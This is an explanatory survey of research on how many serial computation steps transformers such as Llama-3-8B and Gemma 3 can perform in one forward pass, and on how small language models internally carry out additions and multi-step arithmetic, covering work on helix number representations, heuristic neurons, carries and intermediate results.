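Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth, or number of steps in a row, of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps because it multiplies and then applies a cutoff. The second takes 4 because it multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the cutoff. The output takes 3 because it multiplies and then adds in two rounds, so the total depth is 9. Doubling the width to eight units would raise the total only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

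Formally, for a network f with S parameters,

depth(f) = the smallest possible longest path, over all circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in S.

The size limit rules out circuits that simply list the right answer for every possible input. Opaque serial depth applies this count to the stretches of computation between readable points. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds based on one particular circuit.

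Redwood Research proposes a version called NLS depth, with a fixed rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, a point qualifies if it meets three conditions: the model first learned what to produce there from human-made text or other media, it can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, and no one has changed it to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can therefore work out the figure before training. But written reasoning still counts as readable even if later training garbles it, so a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's chain of thought.

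### About 2,500 operations in Llama-3-8B

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (the length of each vector) and S is now the number of tokens in the sequence. Most of the depth comes from long sums inside each layer. Three of them run over the hidden size, one over the wider MLP, one over the vector inside an attention head and one over all the tokens. The formula assumes an MLP four times as wide as the hidden size and attention heads of about 128 numbers, and folds these into the 4 and the 17.

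Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and a maximum sequence of 8,192 tokens. Since 4,096 is 2¹² and 8,192 is 2¹³, the depth is 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 32 × 78 = 2,496. Changing one number at a time shows that the depth depends mostly on the number of layers.

| Model and input | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 8,192 tokens | 2,496 |
| Same model, six-token sum | 2,176 |
| Twice as many tokens | 2,528 |
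| Twice the hidden size | 2,624 |
| Twice as many layers | 4,992 |

These units are elementary operations, such as one multiplication or one round of adding, not steps of reasoning. About 70 of the 78 operations in each layer only add up long lists of numbers, whatever the prompt. A depth of 2,496 therefore doesn't mean that Llama-3-8B can reason through 2,496 steps, or even do 2,496 sums like 42 + 20. Adding a hundred filler tokens after the six-token sum would raise the depth by 128, but only because attention would have more positions to add up.

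The figure also depends on how the researcher counts, so only figures from the same method are comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, Redwood Research calculates a depth of 1,954. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 attend to only 512 tokens and have a depth of 73 each. The other four attend to the full 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 79 each, and producing the output token adds 32. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model. Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several small operations. It also treats some rescaling as parallel that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as sequential.

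Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures for the whole Gemma 3 family show how depth changes with size.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Redwood Research finds a similar pattern across open models, where depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size, which spans about the whole range of small models, less than doubles the depth.

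According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above 17,000. That is about seven times the figure for Llama-3-8B, but part of the difference comes from how the measure works. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, gets about 12,200 of its depth from repeatedly rescaling small tables of numbers. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition, because the rescaling has no learned parameters and works on only 16 numbers at a time. Models that loop their layers or feed vectors back into the first layer can go far above 17,000.

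### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Each depth figure describes one network. Complexity theorists study the more general question of which problems a transformer can still solve as the problem size grows and the number of layers stays fixed.

The usual answer is that one forward pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Fixed-depth circuits can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, such as its square or cube. The gates may include threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on earlier work to show that a function in TC⁰ can approximate any fixed-depth transformer extremely closely. Under standard assumptions, such a transformer therefore can't decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network of points and links, so it must fail on some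 large networks, though it may manage small ones.

Making a transformer wider does little to help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, which is impractical. Adding a little depth helps much more. A transformer can solve the path problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so an input of a million tokens would need only about twice as many layers as one of a thousand.

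Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit because each new token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs in this field typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer and write down the computer's state at each step. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time (the class P), a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises. With no limit on written steps, a transformer can run any computer program.

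A few written steps don't have this effect. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also shows that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Applying these results to small models requires caution. They depend on TC⁰ being smaller than classes such as P, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes as a belief and not a theorem. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't settle whether a 32-layer model can solve an expression with five operations. Finally, a proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them.

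### Which arithmetic needs steps in a row?

Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so it needs no extra layers as the list grows. An attention head computes weighted averages, so if the model stored A, B and C on a simple numerical scale, one head could average them with equal weights, and multiplying by three would give the sum. Subtraction only requires flipping a sign first. A correct answer to A + B + C, or to 42 + 20 − 15, is therefore weak evidence of serial reasoning, since the model may never have computed A + B.

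Nested expressions that mix operations are harder. Evaluating them is at least as hard as evaluating nested formulas in logic, and complexity theorists believe no fixed depth is enough for that in general. The same goes for applying functions one after another, where each output is the next input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, transformers had to combine a series of reorderings of five items. Without writing out intermediate steps, they were right about 20 percent of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among five answers.

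Even these problems don't need one layer, or one round of work, for every operation. Take a problem from meemi and Järviniemi's *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, in which a pile starts with 11 rocks. Someone adds 4, doubles the pile, adds 1, multiplies by 5 and adds 3. Working left to right gives 15, 30, 31, 155 and finally 158, five operations in a row. A parallel method can combine operations before it knows how many rocks there are:

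1. The first two operations turn any number x into 2x + 8, and at the same time the next two turn any x into 5x + 5.
2. Putting 11 into the first rule gives 30, while adding the final 3 to the second rule makes it 5x + 8.
3. Putting 30 into the new rule gives 158.

This method saves more rounds on longer problems, because the number of rounds increases only with the logarithm of the number of operations, but each round takes more work. There's no evidence that language models use it, but because it's possible, a correct answer to a five-operation problem doesn't prove that a model took five steps in a row. Greenblatt's random expressions are somewhat better tests, because many include division with rounding, which can't be combined with other operations into a simple rule like 5x + 8.

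| Problem | Depth it needs as it grows |
|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting a list of numbers | Fixed |
| Looking up several unrelated facts | Fixed |
| Nested expressions with mixed operations | Thought to grow, but slowly |
| Applying functions one after another | Thought to grow, but slowly |

### Can a model work on two problems at once?

A model that can take five steps on one problem should be able to work on a second problem at the same time. meemi and Järviniemi tested this on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. They trained it further on examples of each task and had it answer with a single number.

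With one pile of rocks, the model learned to handle up to five operations. When asked for the total of two piles, it could handle three operations on one pile and one on the other, but its accuracy was low with three on one and two on the other. It therefore handled about as many operations in total with two piles as with one, although working on both piles in parallel should have allowed up to twice as many.

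In another task, the researchers gave the model a table that reordered the numbers 1 to 30 and asked where a number ended up after several applications. For example, if 25 leads to 20 and 20 leads to 15, two applications take 25 to 15. The model learned to follow several applications of one table, though its accuracy fell gradually as the number of applications grew. The researchers then gave it two tables of six numbers each and asked for the sum of the two results. It was almost always right with one application of each table but failed with two of each. It had some success with one application of the first table and two of the second, but none with two of the first and one of the second. A third task used number sequences in which each term depends on the previous two. The model usually failed to learn even the simplest problems with two sequences.

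The same model learned to add about 50 numbers without reaching an obvious limit. That fits the theory, since addition doesn't need more depth as the list grows. The researchers also took the result as a sign that the model uses different methods for plain sums and for mixed expressions.

One commenter doubted the negative result because OpenAI does not explain how its training service works. The service may have adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which could be too little to teach a new skill. The researchers answered that the training had clearly helped, since the model was right only about 60 percent of the time on two applications of a six-number table when it was given 50 examples in the prompt instead. They also tried to repeat the tests on open models but lacked the hardware to train one with seven billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about small open models.

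Newer models do some work in parallel, at least with facts, since Claude Opus 4.5 can usually recall two numbers and add them. GPT-3.5's failure therefore probably reflects what that model had learned rather than a limit on transformers.

### What the depth limit rules out

A small model such as Llama-3-8B can't carry out hundreds of steps in one forward pass if each step depends on the last, so it has to write down intermediate results along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as an example. Under widely held conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain, so a model should struggle to do much planning between one token and the next.

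Even in a 1,000-token reply, the longest chain of unwritten steps is only about as deep as a single forward pass. To take more steps in a row, the model has to pass information through the tokens it writes, either in plain language or as encoded reasoning.

The few calculations in a GSM8K problem could fit into 32 layers, yet Llama-3.1-8B fails most of these problems without written working, so limited depth alone doesn't explain its failures. Added depth also doesn't seem to explain much of the recent progress in frontier models. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years, and it reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said GPT-6 Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Redwood Research estimates that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, so added depth may have played some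 part.

A small model may fail at a multi-step calculation because its individual steps are unreliable, or because it has learned them in the wrong layers. Suppose a model has learned to multiply only in layers 15 to 20. It can do several multiplications there in parallel, but if one needs the result of another, the second one would have to happen after layer 20, where the model can't multiply. The number of steps a model can take in a row therefore depends on how many layers it uses for each calculation and where those layers are.

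## How does a small model carry out a single sum?

The best-studied calculation in small models is a sum of two numbers, such as the 42 + 20 inside 42 + 20 − 15. Researchers know roughly where in the network this sum takes place, but they disagree about what the network does there. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that find an algorithm and studies that find a collection of rules of thumb, so the dispute over reasoning and pattern matching already arises for a single addition.

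### The route from the numbers to the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, does arithmetic, and checked their findings on three other models with about three to seven billion. They used activation patching on pairs of questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" For each attention block and MLP, they replaced its output on one question with its output on the other, and measured how far this moved the model's prediction towards the other question's answer.

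The first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, the large effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. The researchers repeated the test with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to find out which parts carry the numbers and which carry the answer. With these pairs, pasting in a vector that holds only the answer should change nothing. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply, while the effect of attention stayed about the same. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last position and the later MLPs turn them into a result.

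*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found the same route in Llama-3-8B. One attention head copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator and a third copies the second number. These three heads and three others were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on addition. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. If a sum inside a longer problem takes the same route, at most half of the layers remain for any step that needs its result.

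### Numbers as angles

According to the first account of what the MLPs do, the model stores each number as a set of angles and adds the angles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested this account on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 percent of the sums, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

A number's last digit can be shown as an angle on a dial with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36° apart. To add 47 and 28, 47 sits at 7 × 36° = 252° and 28 sits at 8 × 36° = 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, the last digit of 47 + 28 = 75.

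This dial has a period of 10, meaning it returns to the same angle every ten numbers. It has the same angle for 25, 75 and 95, so the model needs other dials to tell them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify four main periods.

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 28 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
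| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 100.8° | 270° | It ends in 75 |

The dial with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. A small error would turn 75 into 74 or 76, and the shorter periods help to rule these out. To separate 75 from 175, the model also has a component that simply grows with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. In symbols, the vector for a number a is approximately

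C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's vectors. The bracket holds nine numbers, while each of GPT-J's vectors has 4,096.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark pasted the fitted vector into runs on other sums and measured how much this raised the score of the answer for the pasted number. For comparison, they also pasted in the real vector and a summary made from the nine directions in which the real vectors vary most. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J.

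| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine-direction summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect, and more than the summary does. Deleting the helix from the vectors harms addition about as much as deleting the vectors entirely. For multiplication, division and the simple equation, the summary recovers more, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

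Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the angles through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards turn it into scores for the possible answers.

The hard part is producing the new helix, because adding two cosines doesn't give the cosine of the combined angle. The correct rule is

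cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y.

For 47 + 28 on the ten-digit dial, the right side is −0.095 − 0.905 = −1, the cosine of 180°. The researchers suspect that the model uses a rule like this, but they could not find the calculation in the network. Their account therefore describes the input and output of the central step, but not how the model computes one from the other.

### Rough size and exact remainder

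An earlier study shows why a model would need both long and short periods. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 percent right. They then filtered out either the long-period or the short-period waves from its attention or MLP outputs.

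Removing long-period waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 35.9 percent. The wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing short-period waves from attention cut accuracy to 78.4 percent, with errors smaller than 6. The model uses the long waves to get the rough size of the answer and the short ones to find the exact number.

In this model, attention does much of the exact computation, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLPs do nearly all the computation in GPT-J. The extra training on addition may explain the difference, or the two models may have learned different methods. Zhou and colleagues found similar periods in GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 without extra training, but they inferred them from the pattern in the outputs and the kind of errors. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93 percent were off by a multiple of 10.

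The waves seem to come from the models' general training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL network on addition from scratch, it didn't form them and reached only 94.4 percent accuracy. A much smaller version with 124 million parameters reached 54 percent from scratch, but 100 percent when it started with the number vectors of a model already trained on text.

### A bag of heuristics

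Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. A neuron here is a single unit of an MLP. It responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its response. The researchers recorded when each neuron responded and used the logit lens to see which answers its fixed vector favoured.

In Llama-3-8B, many neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, to a digit pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. The researchers call these rules heuristics and argue that the model answers by combining many unrelated ones, a "bag of heuristics".

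Three rules would be enough to solve 47 + 28. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 70 to 80, another boosts multiples of 5 and a third boosts odd numbers. 75 is the only answer that all three boost, although none of them has computed it.

About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each layer of the upper half of Llama-3-8B were enough for high performance on each operation. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one rule. The matching is fairly loose, because a neuron counts as a match if the rule predicts at least 60 percent of the problems the neuron supports most strongly.

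Two ablation experiments support the account. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, more than it fell on other problems. In the second, they removed only neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem, which did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The results were similar in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

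In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined. The model is therefore unlikely to have first learned a different method and later replaced it with heuristics, though they did not examine the first 23,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

The account is better at predicting which neurons matter than which answers will be wrong. Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker. Some neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and don't favour any sensible answer. They seem to prepare information for later layers, and the account explains little of what those layers do with it.

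### Do the two accounts describe the same neurons?

The accounts disagree about how the computation is organised, since one describes a single method and the other describes many unrelated rules. The parts they describe are much harder to tell apart, because the same neuron can fit both accounts. A neuron that responds whenever the answer is a multiple of 5 follows a remainder rule, but its response also repeats with period 5, like a wave. Similarly, a neuron that favours a broad range of answers can act as part of a long wave.

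*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the two sets of parts overlap. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent.

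Individually, the 28 neurons look like heuristics. One, for example, responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, which is a remainder rule of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Within each group, however, the neurons' outputs combine into a vector that points to the angle of the sum, as the trigonometric account predicts.

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts this to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the vector into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. This reuse is hard to explain if the model has only memorised rules for written sums.

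Still, nobody has shown that these models have an addition method that works for numbers of any size. GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. It solved 80.5 percent of additions with numbers below 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, but only 23 percent with numbers up to 300 in tests by Nikankin and colleagues. Some of the difference comes from the prompt, because Kantamneni and Tegmark told the model to output only a number.

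The two accounts therefore probably describe the same neurons at different levels, at least in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. It is less clear how the neurons add the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum explains Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and suspect that its gated MLPs allow other methods. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two values computed separately from the incoming vector, and the rule for adding angles requires this kind of multiplication. Feucht and colleagues found that in the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input from each value, but in plain addition none of them separates the inputs as cleanly.

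Most of this evidence comes from bare expressions such as "47 + 28 =", and a model may handle a sum in a word problem differently. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a circuit that handled simple text prompts failed on word problems and code. The paper aims to test whether a model uses the same heuristic neurons for all of these formats.

### Digits and carries

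People usually add long numbers one digit at a time and carry a 1 when a column reaches 10. The dials need no carry for 47 + 28, because turning the period-100 dial by 28 moves it from 47 to 75. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo-2-7B. All three models read and write a three-digit number as a single token, so the input does not force them to work digit by digit.

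The researchers tested the groups by patching, which replaces neurons' values with those from a different sum. Llama-3-8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. If the units neurons are given their values from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. Across 200 additions, swaps like this produced exactly the intended answer 51 percent of the time for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were only 15 to 33.5 percent.

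These groups are far from a minimal explanation, since in Llama-3-8B they include about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in an average layer. For each group, the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best. In a small check by eye of the strongest neurons, they found rules about odd and even results in the units group and rules about ranges in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be pieces of these digit circuits.

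The digit groups don't seem to handle carries. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231, the answer shifted mainly towards 572. If those neurons had also carried the 1 from 7 + 5, the answer would have been 582.

Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, with 45.7 percent too low and 27.9 percent too high. Missed carries don't explain these errors, because they would make the low answers more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such pattern. The two researchers attribute the errors to the final layers, which turn the helix into an answer. Numbers ten apart have the same angle on three of the four dials, so an answer that is off by 10 can easily get a high score.

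Carries are harder for a model that writes its answer one digit at a time. For example, 447 + 552 is 999, but 448 + 552 is 1,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the input. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B handles this, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column by a quantity that they call the carry potential,

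Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 447 + 552, Φ is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. For 448 + 552 it is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1, so the carry is 1.

In Qwen3-4B's last layer, the vectors change smoothly as Φ rises, and errors are most common where Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then in effect rounds it, so when Φ is close to a whole number, a small error makes a digit off by one. Probes could often read the correct digit from the vector even when the model wrote the wrong one. This evidence shows how the last layer represents a carry, but not which earlier parts of the model compute it.

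A model can learn explicit carries if its training requires them, as *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports for a small model trained on multiplication.

### What would count as a full explanation?

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sets a strict standard. It requires researchers to understand the algorithm and the parts that implement it, and to identify and test every kind of special case. It also requires the model to make at most one error in a million problems. Several tiny two-layer transformers that the team trained only to add met this standard.

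The limit is so strict because of the special cases. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, a carry passes through every column, which happens in only 0.002 percent of five-digit sums. An earlier one-layer model was right about 99 percent of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through three or more columns. The two-layer models first mark each column as a certain carry, a possible carry (when its digits add to 9) or no carry, and then combine these marks. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B's 98 percent accuracy is weak evidence that its method is complete.

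For general language models, researchers use weaker tests, such as keeping only the parts thought to do the calculation and replacing everything else with averages. In Llama-3-8B, the attention heads and MLPs that Nikankin and colleagues identified preserve 96 percent of the correct answer's score, relative to the highest score, across the four operations. This locates the computation, but it doesn't show that researchers understand the parts, because they still run on their real values.

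A harder test replaces the real values with ones the explanation predicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark first kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1 percent, and replaced the rest with averages. The model still solved 80 percent of the sums. They then replaced the inputs of the remaining neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, and the model kept about three quarters of that performance. The formula therefore seems to reproduce about 60 percent of the sums GPT-J can do. The other 40 percent remain unexplained, and even for the 60 percent, nobody has found how the neurons combine the two angles.

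There is no comparable figure for Llama-3.1-8B, although it adds much better than GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues explain most of what one MLP does but may miss neurons with long periods, since most of their reduced model's errors involve two large numbers. Nikankin and colleagues removed heuristic neurons from Llama-3-8B but did not run the model on values predicted by the rules alone.

Researchers understand multiplication even less. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B got 84 percent of multiplications and 97 percent of additions right. It needs about 20 attention heads for multiplication and six for addition. Baeumel and colleagues did not study multiplication.

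## Do small models compute intermediate results internally when a problem has several steps?

A small model that can add 42 and 20 doesn't necessarily do that addition when answering 42 + 20 − 15. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can do nearly all of the arithmetic in such problems at the last position, just before the answer. The model therefore doesn't need to compute 62 at the position of "20" and pass it on. It is harder to establish whether the model computes 62 at the last position, and the evidence varies between models and types of problem.

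### Where Llama-3-8B does the arithmetic

Mamidanna and colleagues used two methods to remove as much of the network's computation as they could while it still solved A + B + C.

Context-aware mean ablation stops information from moving between tokens in the early layers by replacing each position's vector with its average over problems that have the same token there. In 42 + 20 + 15, the average for "20" still represents a 20 in the middle of a three-number sum, so the early layers can do general preparation, but the average can't contain the intermediate result, 62. Four simpler methods, such as running each token through the early layers alone, reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

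Attention-based peeking restricts which positions a token can receive information from. The researchers set the attention scores for the blocked positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. They always let each token attend to itself and to the marker that opens the prompt, because the model breaks down without that marker.

They combined the methods in three steps:

1. They blocked all exchange between tokens for more and more layers. Accuracy stayed high with the first 15 of the 32 layers blocked and collapsed at 16.
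2. In the remaining layers, they allowed only the last position to receive information from the others. Accuracy didn't fall.
3. They reduced the number of layers in which it could do so. Two were enough (layers 15 and 16, counting from zero).

In the layers after that, the last position computes on its own. The reduced network solved 99.5 percent of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved. The table gives the full models' accuracy and the share of their correct answers that the reduced network reproduced.

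| Problem | Llama-3-8B accuracy (%) | Kept (%) | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |

The researchers chose the layers using only A + B + C in Llama-3-8B. The same layers also work for the other forms and the later model, except for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, which the full model rarely solves either.

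Very few attention heads do the transfer. The two layers have 64 heads in total, and the reduced network still solved 95.5 percent of A + B + C problems after the researchers removed 59 of them. Of the important heads, one attends to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. The last position therefore seems to receive three separate numbers rather than a partial sum and the remaining number.

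This route works for bare sums and for simple wordings such as "The sum of A and B is", but it fails on the shortest word problems. When one person has A cookies and another has B, the full model gives the right total 99.8 percent of the time, but the reduced network gets only 0.5 percent of those answers right. It does no better on a line of Python code. Word problems must require the model to move information between tokens in ways the reduced network can't, and some of that information could be intermediate results.

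### In sequence or all at once?

The experiment is strong evidence against one kind of step-by-step working, in which the model computes A + B at one token and adds C at another, but it doesn't rule it out. An ablation shows which computations a model doesn't need, and the intact model might still compute A + B redundantly at the second number. But the heads that fetch the three numbers behave much the same in the full model, so any redundant computation probably contributes little.

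Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether the last position combines the three numbers in one step or several. They suggest that arithmetic lacks the hops between layers found in studies of chained facts, where a model finds one fact in earlier layers and uses it in later ones. But fifteen layers remain after the transfer, and the answer begins to appear in the logit lens only around layer 24. Between those points, one MLP could form 62 and a later one could subtract 15.

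The MLPs could also combine all three numbers at once. If the model stores numbers as angles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, it could add the angles for 42 and 20 and subtract the angle for 15 without first computing 62. The reduced network would look the same whether or not the model computed 62 along the way. To find out, researchers have to look for this intermediate result at the last position and check whether the answer depends on it.

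### Traces of intermediate results

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in expressions with two operations. Most of their tests used Qwen2.5-14B, which is somewhat larger than a small model, but Gemma-2-9B showed a similar trend. They took a vector from a run on an expression such as 3 + (6 − 2) and pasted it in at the equals sign of a run on 0 + (0 − 0). The zeros contribute nothing, so an output of 4 means the vector contained the intermediate result, and an output of 7 means it contained the answer.

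Like Mamidanna and colleagues, they found no step-by-step computation across token positions. Intermediate results and answers both appeared at the last position, from about layer 31 of 48. How the intermediate result changed from layer to layer depended on the form of the expression.

| Intermediate result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rises, then falls as the answer rises further | (a + b) + c, (a − b) + c, a + (b × c) |
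| Rises together with the answer | (a − b) − c, (a × b) − c, a × (b + c) |
| Stays almost unchanged | (a + b) − c, (a + b) × c, a − (b + c) |

One would expect the first pattern if the model computes an intermediate result and then turns it into the answer. However, 42 + 20 − 15 has the form (a + b) − c, which is in the last group, so the study provides no evidence that the model computes 62.

The grouping is hard to explain. A plain sum like (a + b) + c doesn't need an intermediate result, yet it shows the clearest trace of one, while (a + b) × c shows almost none. Either the model handles these forms quite differently or the method misses some intermediate results.

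Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on the intermediate results. They used (a − b) + (c − d), which has two intermediate results. Both are readable mainly at layer 33, and the answer is readable mainly from layer 36. For each of these layers, they identified the attention heads that matter most to the MLP and replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a different problem. The table shows how often each value could still be read.

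| Heads replaced | a − b (%) | c − d (%) | Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 36 | 81 |
| Top 16 for layer 33 | 35 | 33 | 27 |
| Top 32 for layer 33 | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| Top 16 for layer 36 | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| Top 32 for layer 36 | 47 | 42 | 21 |

Replacing the heads for layer 33 reduced both the intermediate results and the answer, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the later MLP builds on the earlier one. But these heads carry the original numbers, so replacing them would also harm an answer that the model computed in a single step. With 16 heads replaced, the answer fell by two thirds while the intermediate results fell much less, which suggests that most of the damage to the answer did not come through the intermediate results.

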